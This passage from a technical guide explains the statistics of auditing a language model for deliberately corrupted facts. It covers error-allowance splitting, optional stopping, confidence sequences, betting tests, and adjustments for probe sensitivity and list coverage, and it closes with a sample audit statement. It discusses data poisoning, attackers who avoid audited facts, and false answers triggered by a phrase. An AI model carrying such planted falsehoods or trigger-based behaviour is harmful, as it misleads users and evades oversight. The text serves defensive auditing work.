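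The auditor can fix this by dividing the 5% error allowance among the 20 subjects. The chance that at least one claim is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so allowing each subject 0.05/20 = 0.25% keeps the total within 5%. The limit for each subject then rises from 97 to 192 corrupted facts. Bringing it back to 97 takes 294 probes per subject instead of 150.

The number of clean checks needed for each claim grows slowly as an auditor makes more claims together. In a table by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, showing that a rate is at most 1% takes 299 clean checks for a single claim and 528 for each of ten claims made together.

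They also describe a way to avoid the correction when the auditor needs only a pass or fail against a fixed target. For an audit by subject, the auditor would rank the subjects in advance, test them in that order at the full 5% allowance, and stop at the first failure. A wrong claim can then occur only if the first subject that truly exceeds the target passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But the auditor can't certify any subject after the first failure.

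With the same 3,000 probes, the auditor can still claim that at most 98 facts on the whole list are corrupted. Adding up the limits for the 20 subjects would give 3,840, so the auditor should calculate the overall limit directly.

### Stopping when the results look good

An auditor can check the results after every probe, stop at any time, and report the usual upper limit on the number of corrupted facts, as long as no probe has found corruption. If a model has 99 corrupted facts, the auditor can wrongly report "at most 98" only if the first 3,000 or so probes all miss, and checking along the way doesn't make that more likely.

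An auditor who responds to a hit by adding probes until the limit looks acceptable is more likely to make a false claim. No hits in 3,000 probes, one hit in about 4,700, two in 6,200 or three in 7,650 would each support the claim of "at most 98" if the auditor had fixed the sample size beforehand. But an auditor who tries these sizes in order and stops at the first that works will wrongly make the claim about a model with 99 corrupted facts around 11% of the time. Discarding a sample that contains a hit and drawing a new one has a similar effect. With three tries, the auditor would get a clean sample from the same model 14% of the time.

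Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, provide limits that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. The auditor chooses a prior before the audit and, at each point, keeps every number of corrupted facts d for which

chance of the results given d > β × average chance of the results under the prior.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the true number stays within these limits throughout the audit. This holds even if the prior is badly wrong, although the limits are then wider.

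After 3,000 clean probes, the upper limit on the number of corrupted facts is 98 if the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. If the auditor was free to stop at any time, the limit is higher and depends on the prior. A uniform prior gives 360, while a prior that favors small numbers, with an average of ten corrupted facts, gives 106.

Tests of a model's general error rate have the same problem. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary significance test will eventually get a "significant" result even when nothing is wrong. They instead treat the audit as a series of bets against the claim that the model performs well enough. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and places bets that wouldn't make money on average if the claim were true. In that case, the stake would have at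 most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the auditor can reject the claim whenever the stake reaches that level.

An auditor could test the claim that a model is right at least 95% of the time on some subject by betting that it is right only 85% of the time. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.15/0.05 = 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.85/0.95 ≈ 0.89. Three wrong answers in a row multiply the stake by 27, which is enough to reject the claim.

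*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) covers early stopping when an auditor follows several streams of results at once. According to the paper, auditors can merge sequential tests into one valid test, but nobody has established limits on how long the merged tests take on average.

An audit that finds nothing supports a narrower claim if its probes were chosen based on earlier answers than if they were chosen at random. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the claim that a model has no sizable weak area from the claim that a particular auditor's strategy won't find one. The two become equivalent only if the strategy is certain to find any such area eventually and the budget is very large. If an auditor follows hunches and finds nothing, the result mainly shows that those hunches were wrong.

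### Allowing for sensitivity and coverage

When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The thoroughness of the search corresponds to sensitivity in a model audit.

If every probe of a corrupted fact has at least an 80% chance of revealing the corruption, the auditor can divide the limit by 0.8. For 3,000 clean probes, this raises the limit from 98 to about 123. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that this method is valid when the minimum sensitivity is known. They also show that false alarms can only make the limit more cautious, provided the auditor counts them as hits.

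An auditor who dismisses suspicious answers as ordinary errors has to allow for dismissing some corrupted facts by mistake. At a 5% error rate, 3,000 probes of a clean model produce about 150 wrong answers, and the auditor has to explain each one before calling the result clean. If this follow-up wrongly dismisses one in ten corrupted facts, overall sensitivity falls to 0.72 and the limit rises to 137.

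The auditor rarely knows the sensitivity exactly. Suppose the auditor implants 50 false facts in a copy of the model and the probes reveal 40 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 0.8, but the true value could be lower. The auditor can split the error allowance again, with 2.5% for the sensitivity and 2.5% for the random draw. The sensitivity is then at least 0.66, and the limit for the list rises from 123 corrupted facts to 183. Even this higher limit assumes that the attacker's false facts are as easy to expose as the auditor's.

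Coverage is harder to account for, because probes of listed facts provide no evidence about unlisted ones. If the auditor assumes that each corrupted fact had an independent 50% chance of being on the list, then at a sensitivity of 0.8 the limit for the whole model is about 248 corrupted facts. But that figure depends on a guess about the attacker, who may have deliberately avoided the list. The auditor should therefore report the limit for the list as the finding and give any figure for the whole model separately, with the assumption behind it.

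### A model statement

An auditor who obtained the result in the running example, with a sensitivity of 0.8 that includes the follow-up checks, could report it like this:

> The auditor tested version 4.1 of the model against the second edition of the fact list, which contains 100,000 facts. The auditor set the number of probes, the grading rules and the follow-up checks in advance. After the developer had fixed the model's weights, the auditor drew 3,000 different facts at random, kept the selection secret until testing was over, and asked one direct question in English about each. The model answered 150 questions wrongly, but after follow-up questions and expert review, the auditor attributed all 150 answers to ordinary errors and confirmed no corrupted facts. Assuming that the probes and follow-up checks together reveal at least 80% of the corrupted facts they target, the auditor concludes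 with 95% confidence that at most 123 of the listed facts are corrupted. Under the same assumption, the audit had a 95% chance of detecting any corruption only if at least 124 facts were corrupted, and about a 22% chance if ten were. If the probes and checks reveal only 50% of corrupted facts, the limit rises from 123 to 198. The 95% confidence level is the success rate of the method, not the probability that this model is clean. The audit does not cover facts outside the list, other versions of the model, or false answers that appear only after a trigger phrase, in another language or during a longer task.
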